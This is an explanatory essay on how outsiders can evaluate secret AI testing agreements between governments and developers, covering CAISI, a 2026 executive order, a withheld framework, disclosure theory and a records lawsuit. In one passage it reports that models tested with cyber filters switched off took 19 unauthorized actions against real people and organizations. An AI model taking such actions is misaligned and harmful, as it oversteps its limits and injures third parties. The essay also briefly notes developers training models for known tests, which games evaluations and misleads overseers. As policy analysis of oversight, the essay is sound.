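# Evaluating AI governance agreements whose terms are confidential

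## The agreements and what is kept secret about them

AI governance agreements between governments and the companies that build advanced AI systems set out which systems officials may examine, when and on what conditions, and what they may do with the findings. Governments usually announce these agreements and name the companies that have joined. They publish much less about what each side has agreed to do, how the testing works or what the testers found, so legislators, researchers and the public have to judge agreements they mostly cannot read.

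The companies, or AI developers, train large general-purpose models. OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. A frontier model can find flaws in important software that people have overlooked for years, and whoever has the model can use those flaws for defence or attack. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would give a new model, Mythos, to selected partners first so that they could harden their systems before wider release, according to CBS News in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

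In pre-deployment testing, a government body or another outsider examines a model before its public release. The testers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how far it gets. They often want a version without the usual safeguards, because a released model normally refuses dangerous requests, and testers who see only refusals learn little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

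Two government bodies do much of this work. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### The American testing agreements

The first American agreements date from August 29, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

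On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes testing practice in more detail than the 2024 announcement. Developers often provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. By that date, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

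In the same announcement, NIST disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect directives from the Secretary of Commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not say which clauses had changed. Outsiders can compare the two announcements, which differ in emphasis. NIST wrote mainly about safety risks and ways to mitigate them in 2024, but about national security, voluntary product improvements and the state of international competition in AI in 2026. The difference could reflect new terms or only a new administration's choice of words.

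Neither announcement specifies how long testers have with a model, whether the developer must respond to their findings, or who may publish them. The phrase "voluntary product improvements" suggests that the developer decides what to do about the findings, but it comes from a press release, and the contract may be more exact.

CAISI has changed a good deal since May. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who leads the Commerce Department office above it, became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and still no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. It had also stopped publishing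 its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials said anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

### The executive order of June 2026

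President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The signed order has a review window of up to 30 days. Tom's Hardware reports that the earlier draft's window was 90 days.

The text of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is public. In Section 3, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to consult other agencies and build a classified benchmarking process (a standard set of tests) for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a voluntary framework for developers.

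In outline, the arrangement lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides this after consulting other officials, using a threshold of cyber capability. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

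The 30-day period in the order runs up to the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though news reports tend to describe it as the period before release. The order contains no figure for the gap between that date and general release, so timing a public launch against the 30-day limit would measure the wrong interval.

Sources disagree about how voluntary these arrangements are. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and will hear the outcome only "as appropriate". The Next Web describes the combination of classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a preview window as a de facto gate.

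The legal text clearly contradicts the critics here. Their better argument is that companies may face pressure that no legal text would record. Financial Express notes that in June 2026, after a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected the company. A competitor that saw this might not feel free to decline a request. The order also doesn't help a developer that thinks officials have treated it badly, because under Section 5 it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

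### The Voluntary AI Framework

The 60 days ended on August 1, 2026. Officials produced a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Those details come from an index the government supplied in a records lawsuit, which Bot Mutiny summarizes in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Axios noted that the order classifies the benchmarking process and, in its reading, the threshold, but not the framework itself, so policymakers had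 expected to see the details. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The next day the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement and that the administration did not plan to publish it.

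The order lists what the framework should do. No official has said on the record how the seven-page document does it, though unnamed people have described parts of it to reporters. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. What is publicly known about the reviews was disclosed voluntarily. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive".

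Several groups have asked for the text. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signatories including the Center for Democracy and Technology argued, partly in the administration's own terms, that more public discussion would help the government keep its lead over China. But the official position has hardened. Bot Mutiny reports that on October 30 the government withheld all seven pages, partly under the records-law exemption for national security. That fits poorly with the August remark. Officials may have classified the document later, or the remark may have been imprecise.

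The administration has disclosed more about a different agreement than about the Voluntary AI Framework. At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On December 3 officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic), and the White House released a list of deadlines, reproduced in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Under the accord, the companies and people they hire check compliance, and as of November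 the administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to the Associated Press. The public can still check in January whether a company has announced an auditor, while no official information about the Voluntary AI Framework allows even that much checking.

### The British arrangements

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. The institute exchanges information with companies voluntarily.

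Ministers justified the new body partly by pointing out that companies did most of the testing of the most advanced systems themselves, and nobody else could verify the results. The government would provide "publicly accountable evaluations", and the institute would share its findings with regulators, other countries and the public where it could do so safely.

When the British government publishes a memorandum of understanding with a developer, the document states common aims in general language. It does not include the terms of testing, which specify which version of a model the testers get, which safeguards are off, how long access lasts and who may read the report.

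Some such terms must exist, judging by the institute's work. In tests in July 2026, its staff gave models internet access and switched off key filters against cyber misuse. According to Nolan, they then reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Ordinary customers cannot switch off such filters, so the developers presumably agreed to it. The public did not learn the conditions under which the institute obtained this embarrassing result.

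### Six layers of confidentiality

As the British case illustrates, an agreement can be open in one respect and closed in another. There are six separate things that a government or a company can hide:

- Existence: whether there is an agreement at all.
- Parties: which developers and which agencies have joined.
- Terms: what the parties have undertaken, including access, timing, the use of results and the secrecy duties themselves.
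- Test criteria: the tasks, the scoring and any threshold.
- Results: what the testers found.
- Decisions that follow: what the developer or the government did because of the results, such as delaying a release, repairing a safeguard or choosing who gets early access.

The table describes the situation in early December 2026. "Secret" means that officials have classified the information, or hold it and have not released it. "Unknown" means that official statements do not make clear what there is to publish, or whether anyone would publish it.

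| Instrument | Existence | Parties | Terms | Test criteria | Results | Decisions that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Public | Public | Partly public | Partly public | Partly public | Unknown |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Public | Public | Public | Secret | Secret | Unknown |
| Voluntary AI Framework | Public | Partly public | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
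| UK AISI access arrangements | Public | Partly public | Unknown | Partly public | Partly public | Unknown |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Public | Public | Partly public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. CAISI's test criteria count as partly public because the centre names the subjects it tests, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, but not the tasks. Its results also count as partly public because it used to publish reports. For the executive order, "parties" means the agencies to which Trump assigned the work. The last cell for the framework is "secret" rather than "unknown" because the government has confirmed that it holds letters and emails identifying trusted partners, but has withheld them.

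### Four reasons for secrecy

The companies' main concern is trade secrets, because a developer that hands over an unreleased model is lending out its most valuable property. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *New AI Executive Order*, calls the order's confidentiality and intellectual-property protections critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further, including through public records requests. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to withhold results that expose how a model works. It may also be a reason to withhold some of the decisions that follow, since the government says it derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. It hardly applies to the terms, such as the number of days officials may hold a model or their duty to delete it afterwards, because these are not inventions. It also doesn't apply to the existence of the agreements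 or the names of developers that have announced their own participation.

The national security justification for secrecy applies best to the test criteria. A published list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would be useful to a hostile state, and so would detailed results. The justification can also cover some of the agreements' terms, such as those describing how officials store a model that others might want to steal. Beyond that, it is less convincing. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, acknowledged in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none "to hide how the program works". Trump's order gives his view some support, since it classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. The government now maintains that there is something dangerous in all seven pages, but outsiders cannot check this without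 reading them.

Secrecy can also protect candour. Officials give franker advice when their drafts stay private, and a developer that takes part voluntarily may stop volunteering bad news if it expects the press to report it. This argument supports withholding drafts, negotiating records, informal exchanges about results and the debate that precedes a decision. It is weaker for the final terms, which record what the parties agreed and not how they argued. Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying that the framework is still evolving. This related argument is weak, because a government can publish a rulebook and then publish the amendments. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, also argued in The Daily Signal that the agencies carrying it out have no executive privilege to invoke.

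The narrowest reason for secrecy is to keep models from learning the test questions in advance. Models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and a developer can also train a model for a test it knows is coming. Once the questions circulate, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. This justifies hiding individual tasks and answers, along with any results detailed enough to reveal them, but only while the testers still use those tasks. The subjects of the tests and every other layer could be public.

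Whether to keep the threshold for a covered model secret is harder to decide than whether to keep the questions secret. Developers who knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it, but without it they cannot tell whether their model will fall under the framework. According to Axios, companies have been asking for clarity on this early in development.

The case for secrecy is weakest for an agreement's final terms, apart from security arrangements and some commercial detail, but the final terms of the Voluntary AI Framework are secret.

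### What it means to evaluate an agreement

Evaluating an agreement means making a reasoned judgement, based on evidence that others can examine, of how well the agreement works or would work. NIST and UK AISI use the word "evaluation" differently, for tests on a model. An evaluation of an agreement is independent if neither the government nor the developers control what the evaluator looks at, concludes or publishes, and the evaluator has no stake in the answer.

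CAISI can check a developer's model from the outside, but it cannot independently evaluate its own agreements because it is a party to them. Private testing firms have a different weakness, since developers can limit their access or do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press notes.

An evaluator can ask four questions about an agreement. The compliance question is whether the parties did what the terms require. The effect question is whether the agreement changed conduct or risk compared with having no agreement. The design question is whether the terms, if followed, would be enough to achieve their purpose. The process question is whether officials and companies made and ran the agreement lawfully, fairly and without favouritism.

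A developer can comply fully with a poorly designed framework. The order provides for access of "up to" 30 days, which sets a maximum but no minimum. If the framework sets no minimum either, a developer could comply by lending its model for one afternoon.

Whether an agreement changes a developer's behavior is also a separate question from whether the developer complies with it. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, 2026). Both happened before the framework was complete. A developer that shares its next model early may be doing so because of the framework, or it might have done so anyway.

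Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) alleges that the administration set up the reviews without any legal authority. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and some smaller developers who were left out fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the large firms. Their objection could be fair even if every party complied with the agreements.

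## What can be judged in theory without reading the terms

There is a simple argument that outsiders cannot evaluate a confidential agreement at all. Evaluating an agreement means comparing what the parties did with what the terms require, and outsiders do not have the terms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second premise is true of the Voluntary AI Framework, since the government has withheld all seven pages, but only partly true of the CAISI agreements, because NIST has described some of their contents in its announcements. The bigger problem is that the first premise leaves out every question an evaluator could ask except the one about compliance.

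### What each question requires

The four questions need different information, and only two of them always need the terms.

| Question | Least information an evaluator needs | Are the terms necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The wording of a clause, and a record of the conduct it governs | Yes, though one clause is enough to find a breach of it |
| Effect | Who the parties are, when the agreement began, what happened afterwards, and a credible estimate of what would have happened without it | No |
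| Design | The terms, their purpose, and some knowledge of the risk | Yes, nearly all of them |
| Process | The legal authority officials relied on, who took part, and how officials treated everyone else | Only if the complaint is about a term |

Compliance is easier to disprove than to prove. Suppose an evaluator knew only one clause, which required officials to delete a model after 30 days. Finding the model on a government server on day 40 would prove a breach. The evaluator would need every clause and the related records to prove that the parties had complied with the whole agreement.

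The agreement's effect is hard to judge even with access to its terms, because an evaluator has to estimate what the companies would have done without it. The seven pages would help the evaluator decide where to look for effects, but they contain no information about how the companies would otherwise have behaved.

Outsiders can also answer much of the process question. Protect Democracy's allegation that the reviews have no legal authority depends on statutes and a public executive order, and the smaller developers' complaint depends on who took part in the process. Secrecy is an obstacle when the terms themselves are unfair, for example if a clause promised some companies faster reviews than others.

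Judging the framework's design requires reading its terms, but a public document can limit what secret terms contain. The framework carries out Section 3 of the June executive order, and nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licence or permit. If officials stayed within the order, the framework itself gives them no power to block a release. Someone who believes that a review is adequate only if the reviewers can stop a dangerous release can therefore reject the framework without reading it. But someone who is content with voluntary review can't tell from the order whether this version is any good.

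### Judging effects without knowing the aims

Evaluators of social programmes have a method that does without a programme's own account of itself. The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced it in 1972 and called it goal-free evaluation. The evaluator deliberately avoids learning the programme's stated goals and looks at what the programme does. As UNITAR's *Goal-Free Evaluation* explains, a programme that is meeting its goals should reveal this in its activities and outcomes, so the evaluator loses little by not knowing the goals and avoids the bias that comes from organizing the work around them. (UNITAR is the United Nations' training and research institute.)

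A contributor to AEA365, a blog for professional evaluators, describes how this bias arises. Programme administrators ask her to examine one area but not another, because their funders don't pay for work in the second. The administrators admit that the programme would suffer if it did badly there. An evaluator of a testing agreement could introduce the same bias by taking the agreement's aims from a press release. NIST's 2026 announcement emphasizes national security, and an evaluator who looked only at that might never ask whether early access to models gives the chosen partners a commercial advantage.

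The AEA365 contributor recommends methods such as Outcome Harvesting, in which evaluators collect changes that have already happened and work backwards to find what contributed to them. Similarly, the American organization Consumers Union has tested products for more than 75 years while rarely asking manufacturers about their goals. Its testers still need a standard, so they use buyers' needs. An evaluator of a testing agreement would also need an outside standard, such as whether dangerous capabilities reach fewer people who would misuse them.

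The method fits confidential AI agreements imperfectly. Scriven's evaluators do not know a programme's aims but can watch it at work. The Voluntary AI Framework presents nearly the reverse situation, because the published order contains the broad aims while the government hides the activities. Outsiders can see only outcomes, which are half of the evidence UNITAR has in mind. Goal-free evaluation also has a limited record. A search of the literature from 1972 to 2012 found only about twenty evaluators who said they had done one or were credited with one by others. Scriven's idea is good evidence that judging effects without stated aims makes sense, but weaker evidence that anyone can do it well for an agreement like this.

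Even a perfect study of outcomes could not show whether an agreement is well designed, because outcomes depend on which situations have come up. Suppose the agreement has no procedure for a developer that refuses to repair a flaw the testers found. If every developer so far has agreed to make repairs, the outcomes will look good and nobody outside will notice the gap. Bad outcomes are not a reliable guide either, since the parties may have ignored good terms. To judge the design, an evaluator has to read the terms and think through how they would apply to cases that haven't happened yet, including the rare and severe ones that are the main reason for having the agreement.

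### Evaluating an agreement and checking the evaluation

The argument from secrecy also depends on an ambiguity in the word "outsiders", which can mean people who are not parties to the agreement or people who have not read it. A judge, an auditor or a legislator with a security clearance may be an outsider only in the first sense. If the government lets such a person read the terms, secrecy does not prevent them from independently judging even compliance and design.

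People often confuse the claim that someone independent can evaluate the agreement with the claim that the public can check the evaluation. Either can be true without the other. In a closed review, an independent person reads the secret material and publishes only conclusions, which the public cannot check. An agency could also publish a report on its own compliance together with all the underlying records. The public could check that report line by line, even though no independent person wrote it.

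Someone other than the reviewer must be able to examine the evidence behind an evaluation, but that could be a court or a second reviewer with clearance. Members of the public who read the conclusions can ask who appointed the reviewer and whether the reviewer saw everything they asked for and was free to publish criticism. The answers give the public reasons to trust or distrust the reviewer, but do not allow them to follow the reviewer's reasoning from the evidence.

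Researchers can assess an agreement's effects, and challenge each other's assessments, even when its terms are secret, because release dates, security incidents and companies' public statements are available to everyone. The argument from secrecy therefore supports only a much narrower conclusion, that the public cannot fully check a judgement about compliance or design while the terms are secret.

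### What outsiders can infer from silence

When a party could publish something but chooses not to, that choice is evidence. Economists have worked out how much an observer should infer from it.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can state the exact number, state a minimum or say nothing, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to a guarantee. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing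 the true number.

This result is called unravelling, and it is easiest to picture with many sellers. Those with the fullest boxes say so, which makes the silent sellers look worse on average. The next best then speak up too, and so on until only sellers with empty boxes have nothing to gain from speaking. More surprisingly, Grossman found that unravelling also happens with a single seller who will never meet the buyer again.

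Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data he has about a product but cannot falsify any. He studied equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, and excluded those in which the buyer ignores relevant information. In all the rest, the buyer treats whatever the salesman withholds as unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds by disclosing everything that matters to the buyer.

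If this reasoning applied to AI testing, developers could not hide bad results by keeping them secret. Developers with good results would publish them, and everyone would infer that the others' results were bad.

The theory covers only statements that others can verify, which is one reason it often fails. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy". Sam Altman's description of the government's review of Astra as "productive" is closer to that promise. No fact could prove it false, so outsiders should learn almost nothing from it.

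The other condition is that the observer knows there is something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that his result requires an extreme form of this, because his buyer can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know." He suggested relaxing the assumption, and Dye (1985) did so in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Dye wanted to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, the manager may have no information. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager has bad news or no news, so managers disclose good news and withhold bad news.

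The public is in the position of Dye's investors, since nobody has to confirm that a review under the Voluntary AI Framework took place.

#### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose officials test a new model with probability 0.6. If they test it, the result is bad with probability 0.3, where "bad" means something the developer would prefer to hide, such as safeguards that are easy to bypass. The developer publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. There are three possibilities:

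- Officials do not test the model (probability 0.4), and the public hears nothing.
- Officials test it and the result is good (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42), and the developer publishes.
- Officials test it and the result is bad (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18), and the public hears nothing.

There is a 0.4 probability that officials did not test the model and a 0.18 probability that they tested it and got a bad result. Both lead to silence, so silence has a total probability of 0.58, and the probability that it hides a bad result is 0.18/0.58, or about 31%. If the public learns that officials did test the model, that probability rises to 100%.

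Confirming that a test took place thus raises the probability of a bad result from 31% to 100%, even though nobody has disclosed any terms, criteria or results. Strong suspicion has a similar but weaker effect. If the public thinks the chance of a test was 0.9, the probability of a bad result given silence is 0.27/0.37, or about 73%. For outsiders with limited influence, a list of the models officials have tested may be more useful than it appears, and publishing it is much easier to justify than publishing the results.

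*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, by Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, has a similar example in which a seller's test of a product is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces the result when it shows high quality and stays silent when it shows low quality. Because silence might also mean the test was inconclusive, the buyer thinks somewhat better of a poor product than it deserves.

The 100% figure assumes that the developer publishes every good result. This is a strong assumption when the government has classified the benchmarks, because the developer may not have permission to release a good result. The next table gives the probability that an unpublished result is bad if the developer publishes good results always, half the time or never.

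| What the public knows about testing | Good results always published | Good results published half the time | Good results never published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials test with probability 0.6 | 31% | 23% | 18% |
| Officials certainly tested the model | 100% | 46% | 30% |

In the last column, the public learns nothing from silence, so its probabilities stay where they started, at 18% if a test is only likely and 30% if it certainly happened. A rule that nobody publishes anything therefore protects a developer with a bad result much better than a rule that lets each developer choose. Critics are also wrong to treat every unpublished result as a bad one, unless good results are normally published. Because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, the lack of a report on a particular model is now weak evidence about that model.

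Selective publication can mislead even when everything published is true. In a second version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A careful buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the weakest one reported. Suppose a developer describes four tests in which its model did well, out of twenty comparable tests that officials ran. Readers should assume that the other sixteen went no better than the worst of the four, but they can infer this only if they know that twenty were run.

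#### Whether people draw the inference

The theory assumes that observers are suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. The researchers also asked senders how they expected receivers to act, and asked receivers what they believed.

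Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as Dye's managers do. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Unravelling theory predicts instead that receivers should assume the worst, so withholding should not benefit senders. How much a sender withheld was closely related to how that sender expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

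In the invented example, a receiver who inferred nothing from silence would put the chance of a bad result at 18% instead of 31%. The mistake is largest when silence is most informative, which is when the test certainly took place. The receiver would then put the chance at 30% instead of 100%.

The laboratory result probably carries over to testing agreements in that the public seldom gets the feedback it would need to learn to interpret silence correctly, because the test results stay secret. Journalists and legislators who follow AI differ from players in a laboratory game, though. Some are already suspicious, and when nearly everything is secret they may infer too much from silence.

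### When publishing more makes decisions worse

Everything so far suggests that more information helps outsiders. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, found an exception that matters for testers.

Prat separates two justifications for secrecy. The first is that information would reach a third party, such as a hostile country or a competitor, who would use it to do harm. This covers trade secrets and national security. The second, the argument from candour, is that people sometimes make better decisions when nobody is watching. Prat worked out when this argument holds.

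In Prat's model, an expert works for a principal, who could be an employer or the public. The expert may be good or bad at the job, and neither the expert nor the principal knows which. The expert receives a private signal about the state of the world and then acts, and the action succeeds if it matches the true state. The expert cares only about the principal's opinion of their ability. Prat asks whether the principal should see only the consequence (success or failure) or the action as well.

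His abstract numerical example can be restated as a case of AI testing. Half of all models are dangerous and half of all testers are good. Each tester must either warn about a model or clear it. A good tester's signal is always right for a dangerous model but right only half the time for a safe one. A bad tester's signal is right half the time for either kind of model.

If the public sees only whether the tester was right, the tester's best strategy is to follow the signal. Three-quarters of testers will then be right about a dangerous model (all the good ones and half the bad ones), and half will be right about a safe one, so on average they are right 5/8 of the time.

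Suppose the public also sees the recommendation. Only a bad tester would clear a dangerous model, so clearing one reveals that the tester is bad. A tester who warns correctly gains reputation, and one who warns about a safe model loses none, because good and bad testers make that mistake equally often. Warning is therefore safer for a tester's reputation whatever the signal, and following the signal is no longer an equilibrium. At best, testers give the same recommendation every time and are right half the time. The public gets worse decisions and learns nothing about which testers are good.

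This happens only when one signal reflects much better on the tester's ability than the other. If good testers in the example also recognized safe models at least three-quarters of the time, they could follow their signals in public without damaging their reputations. Publishing recommendations would then leave decisions unchanged and help the public tell good testers from bad ones.

Publishing consequences works differently from publishing actions, because fear of being proved wrong keeps the expert honest. Prat proves that the more likely the principal is to observe consequences, the more openness about actions the principal can safely allow. He infers that actions should stay private until people can see the consequences, and cites Sweden, where citizens have no right to information about a public decision until officials have implemented it.

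#### How far the model fits testing agreements

Prat's argument applies quite well to a tester's individual recommendations, including when the observer is inside government, such as the White House office that reportedly wanted informal reports from CAISI staff. When an office hears a recommendation long before anyone can know whether it was right, the expert is tempted to give the expected answer. Keeping the recommendation from the public would not reduce that temptation.

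Prat's result fits consequences less well because the consequences of testing are hard to observe. If testers warn about a flaw and the developer repairs it, nobody sees the attack that would otherwise have happened. If testers clear a model, serious misuse may take years to appear or may never come to light. Prat's result therefore gives little support for disclosing actions, and a government that followed it strictly would publish neither actions nor consequences. The public then could not tell competent testers from incompetent ones. It would be better to make consequences easier to observe, for example by reporting incidents and retesting models after release, and to publish the testers' earlier recommendations once that evidence is available.

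Test results are closer to the expert's private signal than to either of Prat's categories. Testers who published the raw results would have little room to distort their findings. But if they chose which results to include, the published report would be another action, and they would face the same temptation to give people what they expect.

Prat's model also leaves out much of what worries critics of the Voluntary AI Framework. His expert has no money at stake, no friends among the companies and no political superior to please, so hiding the expert's action cannot conceal favouritism. In a real review it could, and a case for secrecy based on the model has to be weighed against that risk.

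Prat's model does not support keeping the final terms secret. A clause that lets officials keep an AI model for up to 30 days is a standing rule, not a recommendation based on a private signal, and a tester cannot change it from case to case to look clever. Publishing it would not change the tester's incentives. The principal in Prat's model gives up observing only the expert's action, and knows all the rules under which the expert works.

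## What records requests and public templates reveal

Silence is hard to interpret when outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. In the United States, a records request can reduce that uncertainty even if it produces no documents. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, subject to nine exemptions. The exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to (Congressional Research Service, 2020), although other laws may forbid the release of some of the same material.

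If an agency refuses a request, the requester can sue. The government then usually has to produce a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*, which describes each withheld document and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Officials write the index to justify withholding the documents, but they have to be specific enough for a judge to test that justification.

An index can therefore reveal something about documents that stay closed. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal advisory body, produced one in an earlier records case. One entry in NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020) covers a one-page agenda for a working group meeting on April 26, 2019. The commission released the page but blacked out some draft questions. To justify the redactions, it disclosed that the questions were for classified briefings, so readers learned what the group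 was preparing for without seeing those questions.

### The Protect Democracy case

On August 7, 2026, a few days after the White House confirmed that the Voluntary AI Framework was complete, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent the same request to four agencies. They were the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

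Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) covered six categories of records. Three concerned the framework: its complete text, the companies that had joined or that officials had invited or considered, and the legal authority behind it. The other three concerned the terms, companies and legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House had announced in July. Through GOLD EAGLE, the government and AI companies coordinate efforts to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

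Protect Democracy asked the agencies to expedite its request. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". Its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) for the third quarter of the fiscal year shows 144 overdue requests, even though the office had received only 13 new ones and processed 110. The Office of Science and Technology Policy asked Protect Democracy to deliver the request by another route, and the other two agencies missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite it.

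Protect Democracy sued all four on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) stresses that the group is not seeking classified information. The group left the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models out of its request and asked for the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". It asked the court to order a search by September 15 and release of the records, with a Vaughn index, by September 30.

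Protect Democracy's lawyers based their case for urgency partly on the pace of AI development. They argued in the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that each new model that passes through the review is another application of rules that nobody outside can examine in time. They also pointed out that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, on which GOLD EAGLE relied for legal protections, was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed it. They conceded that preliminary injunctions are uncommon in records cases but cited several that courts had granted, including one for records about the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings on the subject.

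The two sides filed a joint report on September 15, in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. Bot Mutiny lists them as the framework's text, records disclosing to AI companies the terms of joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the framework's "trusted partners", and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes.

On October 30, ONCD answered for all four agencies. It said they had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, that all were exempt, and that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which it said came "despite an agreement" the two sides had struck in September. The agreement may have covered only what the agencies would search for and when they would answer, which would fit the narrower request and would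 not have obliged the government to release anything.

Bot Mutiny, a small news site, summarized the index that came with the letter:

| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities | May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

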